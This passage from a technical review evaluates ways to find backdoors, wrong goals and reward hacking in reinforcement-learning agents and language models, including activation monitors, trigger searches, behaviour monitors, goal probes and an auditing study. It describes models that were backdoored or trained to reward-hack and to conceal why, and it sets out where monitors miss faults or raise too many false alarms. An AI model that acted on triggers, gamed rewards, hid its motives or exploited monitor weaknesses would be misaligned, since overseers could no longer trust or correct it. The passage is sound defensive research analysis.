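Picking the best of 720 settings can make a detector look better than it is. Here the effect is probably small, since all nine ROC-AUC scores are close. A defender could also set the threshold without seeing a trigger, by choosing the value that flags 3% of clean episodes.

The choice of neurons is a more serious concern, because Vyas doesn't explain how he selected the 64 from the 256. They may be one layer of the network, but the thesis recommends using the neurons that differed most between the trigger and the goal. If he chose the 64 that way, the test used information that a defender who has never seen the trigger would not have. It is also unclear what the detector counts. The thresholds go up to 80, which 64 neurons could not reach if each counted once, so the count may cover more neurons or add up several steps.

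### What else could set off the alarm

The 92% comes from one backdoored agent and one trigger shape, a cross of lava, although the cross appeared in more than ten positions. Running more episodes would measure this agent's detection rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much the rate varies between agents. In the Bentham's Gaze blog post *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, the researchers say that their method can identify "even the most elusive backdoors", but testing one trigger shape is not enough to support that claim.

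The experiment also lacks two controls. The researchers had a clean agent, but they don't report its activations when it saw the cross. If the detector, recalibrated for the clean agent, flagged most of that agent's episodes with a cross, it would be responding to a rare sight and not to the backdoor. If it flagged only 3% of them, the backdoor would be the likely cause of the detections in the backdoored agent. The researchers also don't report showing the backdoored agent a harmless pattern as rare as the cross, such as an L of lava. A detector that reacted equally to both patterns would still catch the backdoor, but it would also interrupt the agent whenever the scene was unusual.

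The agent's own behaviour could also cause the unusual activations. A triggered agent walks up to lava and prepares to step into it, which a competent agent seldom does in clean episodes. If the activations come from that situation, they might appear only just before the agent steps in. Vyas and colleagues scored whole episodes and don't report how early the alarm came. The agent had the cross in view for an average of 3.2 steps per triggered episode, so an alarm would have to come almost at once to be useful.

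### When triggered episodes are rare

The best setting had an F1 score of 0.94. Together with its detection rate of 92% and false-alarm rate of 3%, this implies that the test contained roughly equal numbers of triggered and clean episodes. Triggers would presumably be much rarer in use, so precision would fall, as it does when few agents are faulty. If one episode in 1,000 were triggered, then in 100,000 episodes the detector would catch 92 of the 100 triggered ones and flag 2,997 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 92 of its 3,089 alarms, or 3%, would be real.

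For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09%. Even if a detector raised no false alarms during testing, a tester would need about 3,300 clean episodes to be 95% confident that its true rate was below 0.09%. Running that many episodes is easy in a gridworld but expensive with a real robot.

One in 1,000 is only an illustration, because an attacker decides when to show the trigger. An agent might run for a year without encountering it and then encounter it several times in a day. Every alarm in that year would be false, and the people responding might well have stopped taking alarms seriously by the time a real one came.

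False alarms add up even faster if a monitor judges each step separately. With a 3% error rate per step and independent errors, a clean episode of 20 steps has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Provoking the backdoor before deployment

Several defences try to find the trigger before the agent goes into use by looking for something that makes that particular agent fail. Their verdicts are model-level, like TrojAI's, but they don't need a labelled collection of agents.

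*BIRD* makes use of a side effect of poisoned training. An attacker who rewards an agent for reacting to a trigger also teaches its critic, or value network, to give high estimates of future reward when the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a change to the observations that raises those estimates as far as possible. They penalise large or scattered changes, because attackers usually use small, solid patches. They then apply the change at every step in a clean environment and calculate

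φ = (reward with the change − reward without it) / (largest possible difference in reward)

A clean agent should score about as well as before, so its φ should be close to zero or positive. *BIRD* reports a backdoor if φ is −0.9 or lower. In Breakout, the true trigger lowered the average score from 298 to 8, which would give a φ of −0.97 if the largest possible difference were 300.

Chen and colleagues tested *BIRD* on five backdoored and five clean agents in each of nine settings. In the Atari game Qbert, its F1 score was 0.909, which means it found all five backdoors and raised one false alarm. It made no mistakes in a team combat game. In You Shall Not Pass, where one simulated humanoid tries to block another, its F1 score was 0.667, the same as it would have scored by flagging all ten agents.

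*BIRD* needs the agent's value network, which an attacker could leave out or replace with a clean one. Its search for small, solid patches also seems poorly suited to finding a rare arrangement of ordinary objects, though none of the nine settings tested this.

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) deals with two-player games, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. The method trains a new opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's reward. This opponent moves for 10 steps against humanoids or 40 against four-legged "ants", then stands still for 50 steps. A clean agent should do well against an opponent that stands still, so if the suspect falls over or earns abnormally little reward, the opponent's moves count as a possible trigger. The method requires playing against the agent many times but doesn't need its weights.

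The test covered 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game. Whether a search succeeded depended on its random starting conditions. For the hardest backdoors to find, which were in the ant game, only 11.6% of starts succeeded. The search never found a trigger in a clean agent, so a user can repeat it until it succeeds. If the searches were independent, 25 of them would find such a backdoor 95% of the time (1 − 0.884²⁵). In a separate test on 50 agents, three starts found every backdoor, while a single start found about 80% of them in three of the games. A typical search took a little over two hours.

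Two features probably made the test easier. In sumo, almost any odd movement by the opponent could make the backdoored agents fall, so it was hardly necessary to find the trigger itself. Also, every backdoored agent had a network with memory, while the clean agents in the running and blocking games did not. This could explain some of the difference in how backdoored and clean agents coped with a strange opponent.

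*Plan2Cleanse* also looks for damaging moves by an opponent, but it uses Monte Carlo planning instead of training a new player. This planning simulates many possible sequences of moves and spends more computation on the promising ones.

SHINE (Yuan et al., 2024) starts with episodes in which the trigger may already have appeared. As Vyas describes it, the method finds the steps that contributed most to a failure, then the parts of the observation that mattered most at those steps. It treats these parts as the trigger and retrains the agent to withstand it. SHINE needs a complete episode, so it can't prevent the first failure.

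BIRD and SHINE failed to repair agents that Vyas had backdoored by editing their weights directly. Vyas did not try Neural Watchdog on those agents, so it isn't known whether reading activations would have worked better.

### Looking for unfamiliar behaviour

In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) try to raise an alarm at the step where the backdoor activates, using only the agent's observations and actions. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that calculates how uncertain each of its predictions is, to 20,000 clean episodes. The model predicts an episode's final reward, but the monitor uses only the uncertainty, which grows when a step is unlike anything in the clean data.

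In the simplest case, with one stored example and no noise, the uncertainty at a distance d from that example is

1 − exp(−d²)

A step close to the example, at d = 0.1, has an uncertainty of 0.01, while a step at d = 2 has an uncertainty of 0.98, almost the maximum of 1. In *PolicyGuard*, a recurrent network summarises each step together with the steps before it, and the model measures distances between these summaries.

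The model needs whole episodes, but at step 30 the rest of the episode hasn't happened yet. Guo and Huang therefore join the 30 observed steps to the endings of stored clean episodes. They calculate the uncertainty at step 30 for each of these artificial episodes and average the middle half of the results. The monitor worked best with more than 64 endings.

*PolicyGuard* compares its defence with earlier ones on three Atari games with patch triggers and four two-player games where the opponent's moves are the trigger. It also tests "hard-coded" backdoors, in which an if-statement switches to a separate malicious policy when the trigger appears. The table gives average ROC-AUC scores for telling backdoored steps from clean ones.

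| Defence | Trained, patch | Trained, opponent | Hard-coded, patch | Hard-coded, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PolicyGuard* | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | – | 0.476 | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | – | 0.500 | – |
| *PolicyCleanse* | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |

STRIP, a method borrowed from image classification, scores best on trained patches. It blends the current image with others and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant. Unlike *PolicyGuard*, STRIP needs the agent's action probabilities. It did no better than guessing on hard-coded backdoors. *PolicyCleanse* had a perfect record in its own tests but scores only 0.718 here, because it was designed to judge whole agents and Guo and Huang adapted it to judge single steps.

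Guo and Huang also report error rates for a newer attack called Q-Incept. *PolicyGuard* caught 75% of backdoored steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but it also flagged about 10% of clean steps. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms, too many for a user to stop the agent at each one. Detection also became much worse when the researchers added strong but harmless random noise to the observations. They don't report a test with rare but legitimate situations, a control the activation study also lacks.

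*BehaviorGuard* looks for drift in the agent's action probabilities. At each step, Yu and colleagues calculate

½ Σ [(p − μ)/σ]²

where p is the current probability of an action, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs, and the sum covers all the actions. (They add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose an agent's three actions have means of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a drift of about 0.6. If they change to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the drift jumps to about 22.

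An alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of clean drift would by itself flag one clean step in 20, so *BehaviorGuard* waits until several steps in a row exceed the threshold. It then replaces some of the agent's actions with the action most common at the same point in clean runs. Yu and colleagues report that the method detects backdoors better and more efficiently than earlier defences in both single-agent and multi-agent games.

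The averages don't account for what the agent observes, which could cause trouble in LavaWorld. A backdoored agent enters the lava by going forward, an action it also uses constantly in clean episodes, so the drift might be small. The replacement actions could also be dangerous, because the barrier moves between episodes and the most common action at step 7 might lead into lava.

Yu and colleagues also use drift to judge whole agents, and they observe it even when no trigger is present. In Breakout, backdoored agents had more extreme drift than clean ones. In sumo, the backdoored agents' drift was unusually uniform, so the method needs a different version for such games. This comparison needs a baseline from an agent known to be clean, because a backdoored agent compared with its own ordinary behaviour would show no drift until the trigger appeared. Someone who has downloaded a single suspect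 agent may not have a clean one.

### Activations or behaviour

None of the comparisons described above tests an activation monitor and a behaviour monitor on the same triggered agents. Neural Watchdog's ROC-AUC of 0.96 and *PolicyGuard*'s 0.86 are not directly comparable, because the first is for whole episodes of one gridworld agent and the second is for single steps in seven more complicated games. Guo and Huang's comparison includes no monitor that reads activations.

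In the lava gridworld, an activation monitor should be compared with a simple rule that blocks any forward step into visible lava. The agent's view shows whether lava is directly ahead, so this rule would stop the planted behaviour every time, and it would rarely interfere with a competent agent. The rule works only because the tester knows that lava is bad, and in a realistic task testers may not have a list of harmful actions in advance. Even so, the 92% detection rate does not show that reading activations was necessary.

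An alarm based only on the observations would be another useful baseline. In a network without memory, the activations depend only on the current observation, so they can't contain information that the observation lacks. They could still make the trigger easier to detect, because training may have led the network to exaggerate the difference between a cross and other arrangements of lava. If so, an activation monitor should do better than one that looks for unusual observations. Bharti and colleagues' filter partly serves as such a baseline in Breakout, but Vyas and colleagues did not test it in the gridworld or their activation detector in Breakout.

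For hard-coded backdoors, monitoring behaviour may work better than monitoring activations. The switch and the malicious policy are both outside the original network, so a monitor that reads only that network would miss them unless the trigger itself happened to produce unusual activations. A behaviour monitor can still observe the malicious actions.

Reading activations can help most when an agent sees the trigger long before it acts on it, as with the Room Trigger in Colorful Memory. A fair test could run both kinds of monitor on those agents, calibrate them on the same clean episodes, set them to the same false-alarm rate and compare how early each raises the alarm.

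## Laboratory tests of finding a wrong goal inside an agent

Most of the run-time monitors described so far detect departures from an agent's normal behavior, but an agent with a wrong goal may never depart from it. To find this fault, a monitor has to infer the agent's goal and compare it with the one the designer intended.

A monitor could look for a representation of the target (activations that mark the place the agent is trying to reach) or a plan (activations that indicate the agent's later moves). If the agent has a critic, the monitor could also look for a value estimate that rises in the wrong place, as the CoinRun critic's did beside the end wall. But an agent can have a wrong goal without any of these. For example, a policy that goes right whenever it can doesn't need to represent a target or plan ahead.

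### Decoding a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent's activations can contain a readable plan. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushed four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent had no built-in planning procedure. Its network had three layers with memory, each holding 32 activations per square, and it updated these activations three times before each move.

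The researchers looked for two concepts, each defined for every square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will push a box off the square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never, which means the agent won't do this later in the episode. To find the correct values, the researchers let each episode finish and recorded what the agent had done.

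They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read activations. If g is the list of 32 activations at a square, the probe gives each value k the score

l_k = w_k · g

and picks the value with the highest score. Training adjusts only the lists w_k and leaves the agent's network alone. Five lists of 32 numbers make 160 constants, too few for the probe to do much planning of its own. Each probe learned from 3,000 episodes and was tested on 1,000 others.

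Suppose a square has only two activations, g = (1, 0.5), and that w_left = (1, 0) and w_never = (0, 1). "Left" scores 1 and "never" scores 0.5, so the probe predicts "left".

A probe might succeed just because the answer is obvious from the board, so Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes on the raw observation. They compared the two kinds of probe using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five values. Accuracy would be misleading because the agent never uses most squares. If 80% of squares were "never", a probe that always answered "never" would be 80% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.18.

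The probes that read activations did far better than the baseline for both concepts and in all three layers. Also including the eight neighbouring squares barely helped these probes but helped the baseline a lot. The network therefore seems to keep its prediction about a square in the activations for that square. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved. This suggests the agent was refining a plan before acting on it.

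### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the agent computes but doesn't use. To check for this, researchers carry out a causal intervention, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues added a probe's list for the desired value to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

In the two-number example, adding w_never gives (1, 1.5). "Never" now scores 1.5 and "left" still scores 1, so the prediction changes to "never". If the agent uses the same information as the probe, it should now avoid that square.

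The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the "never" list to squares on the short route and a direction list at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of similar size.

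| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe lists | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random lists | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe lists | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random lists | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The probe lists worked better in every layer, but the random lists are a noisy control. On the walking levels, the random lists' success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of lists, so some random changes must have diverted the agent often. The 200 levels of each type are also only rotations and reflections of 25 designs. Even so, the results for the third layer are hard to explain unless the agent uses the information the probes read.

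The study included only an agent with the intended goal, so it did not test whether the method can detect a wrong one. It also did not measure false alarms. A monitor could use the method to see where an agent intends to go before it moves. But the probe's labels come from watching the agent finish thousands of episodes, and someone who can do that in varied levels may notice a wrong goal without the probe. Reading the agent's plan would help most when testers can't run the agent beforehand in the situation that matters.

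### A maze network with a movable target

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that had a wrong goal. The agent was a maze-solving mouse from Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralization, and in training its cheese had always been in the 5-by-5 block at the top right. The researchers tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The mouse therefore pursued both goals, and which one it followed depended partly on the layout.

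A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those channels with values from another maze. The mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

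Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this by calculating the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route to a square. A route on which every correct move has a probability of 0.7 scores 0.7, however long it is. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

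An agent with a wrong goal can still represent the right one, which is the important result for monitors. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse ignored that location, much as it ignores real cheese there. A monitor that found the cheese channels and concluded that the mouse seeks cheese would have passed a faulty agent.

The wrong goal was harder to isolate. Mini and colleagues calculated a list of activation changes that represented the corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. They also knew about the fault before they started and did not measure how often the same analysis would flag a mouse without the fault.

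### How well goals can be decoded

Probes do not always recover what an agent is pursuing, even when the agent has no wrong goal. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer network to predict recorded behaviour in a gridworld, then used linear probes to read the current subgoal from its activations. The probes' accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network, and it fell when the researchers trained the network for more than 100,000 steps. A monitor with this accuracy would often name the wrong subgoal even when the agent was behaving properly.

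*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that looking for goals inside networks may be misguided, because very different networks can implement the same goal. It reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two artificial classification tasks. A second classifier could not tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The objection is weaker against probes that read activations, and TrojAI's detectors did find backdoors from weights alone. But it remains a difficulty for a monitor that has to work on an unfamiliar agent, unlike Bush and colleagues' probes, which were trained on the same agent they were meant to read.

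With language-model agents, testers must also choose when to read the activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded an agent's distance to the goal and its planned actions on a grid. The activations held more information about the layout and longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

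### A policy written as a decision tree

Another approach is to train a policy that people can read directly. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a decision tree in which each node tests whether a certain object is at a certain position in the agent's view. The agent had to cross DistShift, a small gridworld where the goal and the lava stay in the same places throughout training. It solved the task, but the tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, and no part of the tree directed it to the goal.

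When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree. After retraining with random positions, the new tree recognised the goal and the new agent solved the altered boards. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) had already presented the same case.

Marton calls the fault goal misgeneralization, but it is closer to a shortcut that stops working, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing another goal. The fault was also easy to anticipate, because DistShift exists to test for this kind of failure. The study compares one faulty tree with one retrained tree and does not measure how often readers would see a fault in a sound tree.

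Someone who has downloaded a neural network has no tree to read, but could train one to imitate the network. Marton warns that such copies often behave differently. In several control tasks, they earned much less reward than the networks. In DistShift they earned about the same (0.952 and 0.954, compared with 0.951), so an imitation might have exposed the fault there too. However, matching rewards on one fixed board would not guarantee that the copy and the network behaved alike elsewhere.

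### Following every move to its end

In a small gridworld, a tester can also list the agent's move from every square and see where those moves lead. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, did this for agents that are given a goal square and must reach it from any square on the board. The environment and the tested policy are deterministic, so each square leads to exactly one next square, and the moves form a functional graph. Every path through the graph ends at the goal, at another square where the agent stays put, or in a loop.

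Dash's main measure, local goal support, is the share of squares next to the goal from which the agent steps into it. If a goal has four neighbours and the agent enters from one of them, the support is 0.25. If the support is zero, the agent can never reach the goal from elsewhere, because every route passes through a neighbour.

The main test used 20 training runs on an open 8-by-8 board. On average, these agents reached the goal from only 44% of starting squares. Dash predicted that an agent would do badly on any goal with a support of 0.5 or less. This rule had a precision of 92% and a recall (the share of failing goals it caught) of 93%. If half the goals were failing, the rule would also have flagged about 8% of the others. The rule missed some failures because the agent could enter the goal from nearby, but from farther away its moves led to another square or a loop.

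These failures arose in ordinary training, and Dash ran the agent from every square to establish which goals were affected. False alarms count against the precision figure, but the rule judges separate goals within an agent, not whether the agent is sound. An agent may also fail to reach a goal only because it lacks skill. The closest thing to a wrong goal is a graph in which most squares lead to one other place, but that place might just be where the agent gets stuck. The method also uses only the agent's chosen moves, not its activations, although the tester must be able to place the agent anywhere.

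### Reading a learned reward

Sometimes the reward comes from a neural network that has learned to predict what people want. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argued that such a network may be easier to check than the policy trained on it, because a goal can be simple even when the means of achieving it are complicated. They trained reward networks to reproduce known rewards, then computed gradients or blurred patches of the image to find which pixels affected the output.

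In one gridworld, the goal appeared in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner, and the true reward was 1 for reaching it. The gradients showed that the learned reward depended mainly on the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it was based on whether a goal was still visible, since the agent covers the goal on arrival. They tested this with handmade images. The output was close to 1 when the board had no goal and close to 0 when it had two, even when the agent had reached one of them.

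In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. The display changes as soon as the agent scores, so the network could predict the reward without modeling the game. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead.

Here, looking inside a network exposed a fault that the researchers had neither planted nor expected. The fault was in the reward network, though, and it didn't always harm the agents trained with that network. In a new gridworld with goals in both corners, the learned reward differed greatly from the true one, but agents trained on either performed almost equally well.

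The Atari results were similarly mixed. Agents trained on Seaquest's learned reward scored 24% lower without the display (540 rather than 712), but agents trained on the true reward scored 47% lower (934 rather than 1,746). Michaud and colleagues conclude that their tools highlight many irrelevant differences as well as major ones. They did not measure a false-alarm rate.

### Detecting reward hacking from behaviour

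Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran a larger scored test in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, using behaviour instead of activations. They combined six detectors and ran them in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and gridworlds. One detector, mentioned earlier, compares proxy reward with performance on the true objective. Another checks whether the two have stopped rising and falling together, and a third looks for unusual sequences of three actions.

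Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3% contained reward hacking. On the labelled episodes, the combined detector had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. At those rates, it caught about 375 of the 459 hacked episodes and raised about 103 false alarms on the other 1,697, a false-alarm rate of 6%. These results come from the first version, dated July 2025, of the paper later retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

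The reported ROC-AUC is harder to reconcile with those rates. It is 0.808 in the results tables and 0.863 in a graph caption. A detector that only sorted episodes into "flagged" and "not flagged" at these rates would score higher than both, at (0.817 + 0.939)/2 = 0.878, and a finer ranking should normally improve on that.

The combined detector had an F1 score of 0.800, compared with 0.696 for the best standard anomaly detector in the comparison, a network trained to reconstruct normal episodes. But two of the six detectors it combines use the true objective, and removing either one lowered its F1 score to about 0.76. Shihab and colleagues removed detectors only one at a time, so their results don't show how well the other four would perform without the true objective. Their comparison also included no monitor that reads activations.

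### Reward hacking in a language model's activations

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested a monitor that uses internal activations on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They planted the fault by fine-tuning each model on examples of reward hacking, in which an answer exploits a flaw in how it will be graded. For each model, they also trained a control version on ordinary instructions and four more versions on mixtures containing 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples.

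The monitor first passes activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts them into a list of numbers that are mostly zero. A linear classifier then estimates, for each word or word fragment, the probability that the activations came from the reward-hacking version. The monitor averages these estimates over the answer and raises an alarm if the average is 0.5 or more. It was trained only on the control and fully reward-hacking versions, not on the four mixtures.

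The researchers compared its alarms with the judgements of GPT-4o, another language model, which read the answers. The table gives F1 scores.

| Reward-hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
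| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The perfect scores for the control versions presumably mean that the monitor raised no false alarms, although an ordinary F1 score is undefined if there is no reward hacking. The other scores depend on how common reward hacking was. If GPT-4o found it in 82% of a model's answers, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.90.

The classifier also learned to recognise which version of the model was running rather than which answers were reward hacking, so it could be responding to some other effect of the fine-tuning data. And because the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's reading of the answers, they can't show that activations reveal anything the finished text does not. Activations might still allow an earlier warning. In Llama, the monitor's estimate was highest early in the model's written reasoning, but in Qwen it rose towards the end, which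 makes an early warning less likely.

### Scored tests and case studies

Only Shihab and colleagues, Wilhelm and colleagues, and Dash report error rates for a detector. Of these, only Wilhelm and colleagues read activations, and their models learned to hack rewards by imitating examples, not by pursuing reward. The evidence that activations can reveal a reinforcement-learning agent's goal comes from case studies. None of them tested whether a monitor could tell agents with wrong goals from sound ones without knowing which were which.

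Such a test could vary the proportion of training mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and train several mice at each proportion. The tester would label each mouse by moving the cheese and watching where the mouse goes. The monitor would see only mazes with the cheese in the corner, because otherwise it could find the fault by watching too. It would also have to beat a prediction based on the training history, since Brown and Young predicted their agents' preferences well without looking inside them. The test would need many mice without the fault, because a monitor that raised no false alarms on ten of them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

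## Language models as readers of an agent's internal states

A probe measures only what it was trained to measure, so testers have no probe for a fault they haven't thought of. A language model could answer a much wider range of questions about an agent if it could take in the agent's activations. Language models convert each token (a word or word fragment) into a list of numbers before processing it. An adapter, a small trained network, can convert a policy's activations into lists of the same length, and a program can insert these among the lists for the text. The tester then asks in plain English where the agent is heading or what would make it change course.

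No published test appears to have scored a language model on reading the internal states of a game-playing or control policy with a planted fault. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain agents' policies from the context of each decision, not from the agents' activations. The closest evidence comes from a chess system with no planted fault and from language models that read the internal states of other language models.

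### How LLAMIA reads a chess engine

In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) built LLAMIA, which connects the language model Qwen3 to Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess engine, so that the two can work together on chess tasks. They did not set out to monitor the engine.

For each position, LLAMIA takes 1,024 activations from layer 14 of the engine's 15-layer network. An adapter called a projector turns them into 32 "state tokens" that the language model can use. In the largest version, with 14 billion parameters, each token is a list of 5,120 numbers. The 32 tokens together hold 163,840 numbers but no more information about the engine than the original 1,024 activations.

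Training has two stages, and the engine stays fixed in both. The first stage trains only the projector, using about 4.5 million positions. Each position is paired with one of four kinds of question: how good the position is, what the best line of play is, which moves are legal, or how to describe the position briefly. Because the language model is also fixed in this stage, its answers can improve only if the projector produces more useful tokens.

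In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the projector and the language model together on about 850,000 examples of chess tasks. The language model can request the engine's assessment at any point. It then receives the 32 state tokens and a text summary that lists the engine's preferred moves with their probabilities and values. It can also try out a move on the board and get new tokens for the resulting position.

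### What the state tokens added

S I and colleagues trained a second system the same way, with the same engine and language model, but gave it only the text summary. In a third system, they filled the 32 slots with the output of a general-purpose board encoder instead of the engine's activations. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter versions.

| Task | Measure | Board encoder | Text summary | Summary and state tokens |
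|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict human moves, ordinary games | Moves matched | 39% | 45% | 53% |
| Predict human moves, unusual games | Moves matched | 28% | 39% | 49% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by interest | Rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move | Overlap with human wording | 23.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Comment on a game | Score from an AI judge, 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

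(Elsewhere S I and colleagues give 57%, 0.67 and 50.3 for the full system on unusual games, difficulty and explanations. The state tokens lead by a wide margin with either set of figures.)

The gain depends on what the tokens contain. When the researchers replaced 8 of the 32 tokens with tokens from unrelated positions, the correlation for puzzle interest fell from 0.52 to 0.38. A version with the state tokens and no text summary did almost as well as the full system. In Go, a version with 14 billion parameters matched 48% to 50% of human moves, compared with 36% to 39% for its text-only counterpart.

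The AI judge's scores for commentary are weaker evidence, because the same kind of score served as the reward in training. In a separate test, 12 skilled players read commentary on 15 positions and estimated who was winning. On complex positions, their estimates correlated at 0.69 with a strong engine's evaluation when they had read LLAMIA's commentary, and at 0.28 when they had read the text-only system's. This suggests that the state tokens helped LLAMIA give readers accurate information, although only five of the positions were complex.

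The six tasks concern the moves people play, the puzzles people enjoy and the explanations people give, and none requires the language model to report the engine's own goals. A language model could do well on all of them by using the engine's activations as a good description of the board, and still be unable to report a fault in the engine. S I and colleagues also trained a small network to predict three of these targets directly from the activations. It did badly, with a correlation of −0.07 for puzzle interest. Much of LLAMIA's success therefore seems to depend on what the language model does with the tokens, which makes it harder to know whether an answer describes the engine or the language model's own assessment of the position.

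A text summary would also expose some faults by itself. If a backdoored engine gave away its queen when a certain pawn pattern appeared, the summary would list the blunder as the engine's preferred move. State tokens would help a monitor only if they revealed the backdoor earlier than the summary or explained it better. They might not, because training encourages the projector to pass on whatever improves answers to the training questions, and a dormant fault doesn't affect those answers.

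### Putting a language model's activations into words

Researchers have tested readers on planted faults when the model being read is itself a language model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector (the list of activations at one token) and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. If h is the original vector and ĥ the reconstruction, the verbalizer's reward is essentially

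−‖h − ĥ‖²

For example, if h = (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ = (0.8, 0.6), the reward is −(0.04 + 0.04) = −0.08. The reward is higher if the description helps the reconstructor produce an ĥ closer to h. Nobody has to label what the activations mean, although both copies first learn from text summaries that another model wrote.

The planted fault was in a version of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model, and its report counted as a success only if it established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon.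 Listing the model's odd habits was not enough.

Auditors with the autoencoder could identify this cause without access to any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the auditor prompted the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that linked the habit to known reward-model biases. The autoencoder also helped auditors who could search all the training data. It did not help auditors who could search only the pretraining text, where they often found the invented documents almost immediately. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found.

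The result also depended on which layer of the model the autoencoder was trained on. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms related to reward-model bias, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through produced terms for particular biases but not for the idea that connected them. A tester who did not know the fault might have chosen the wrong layer.

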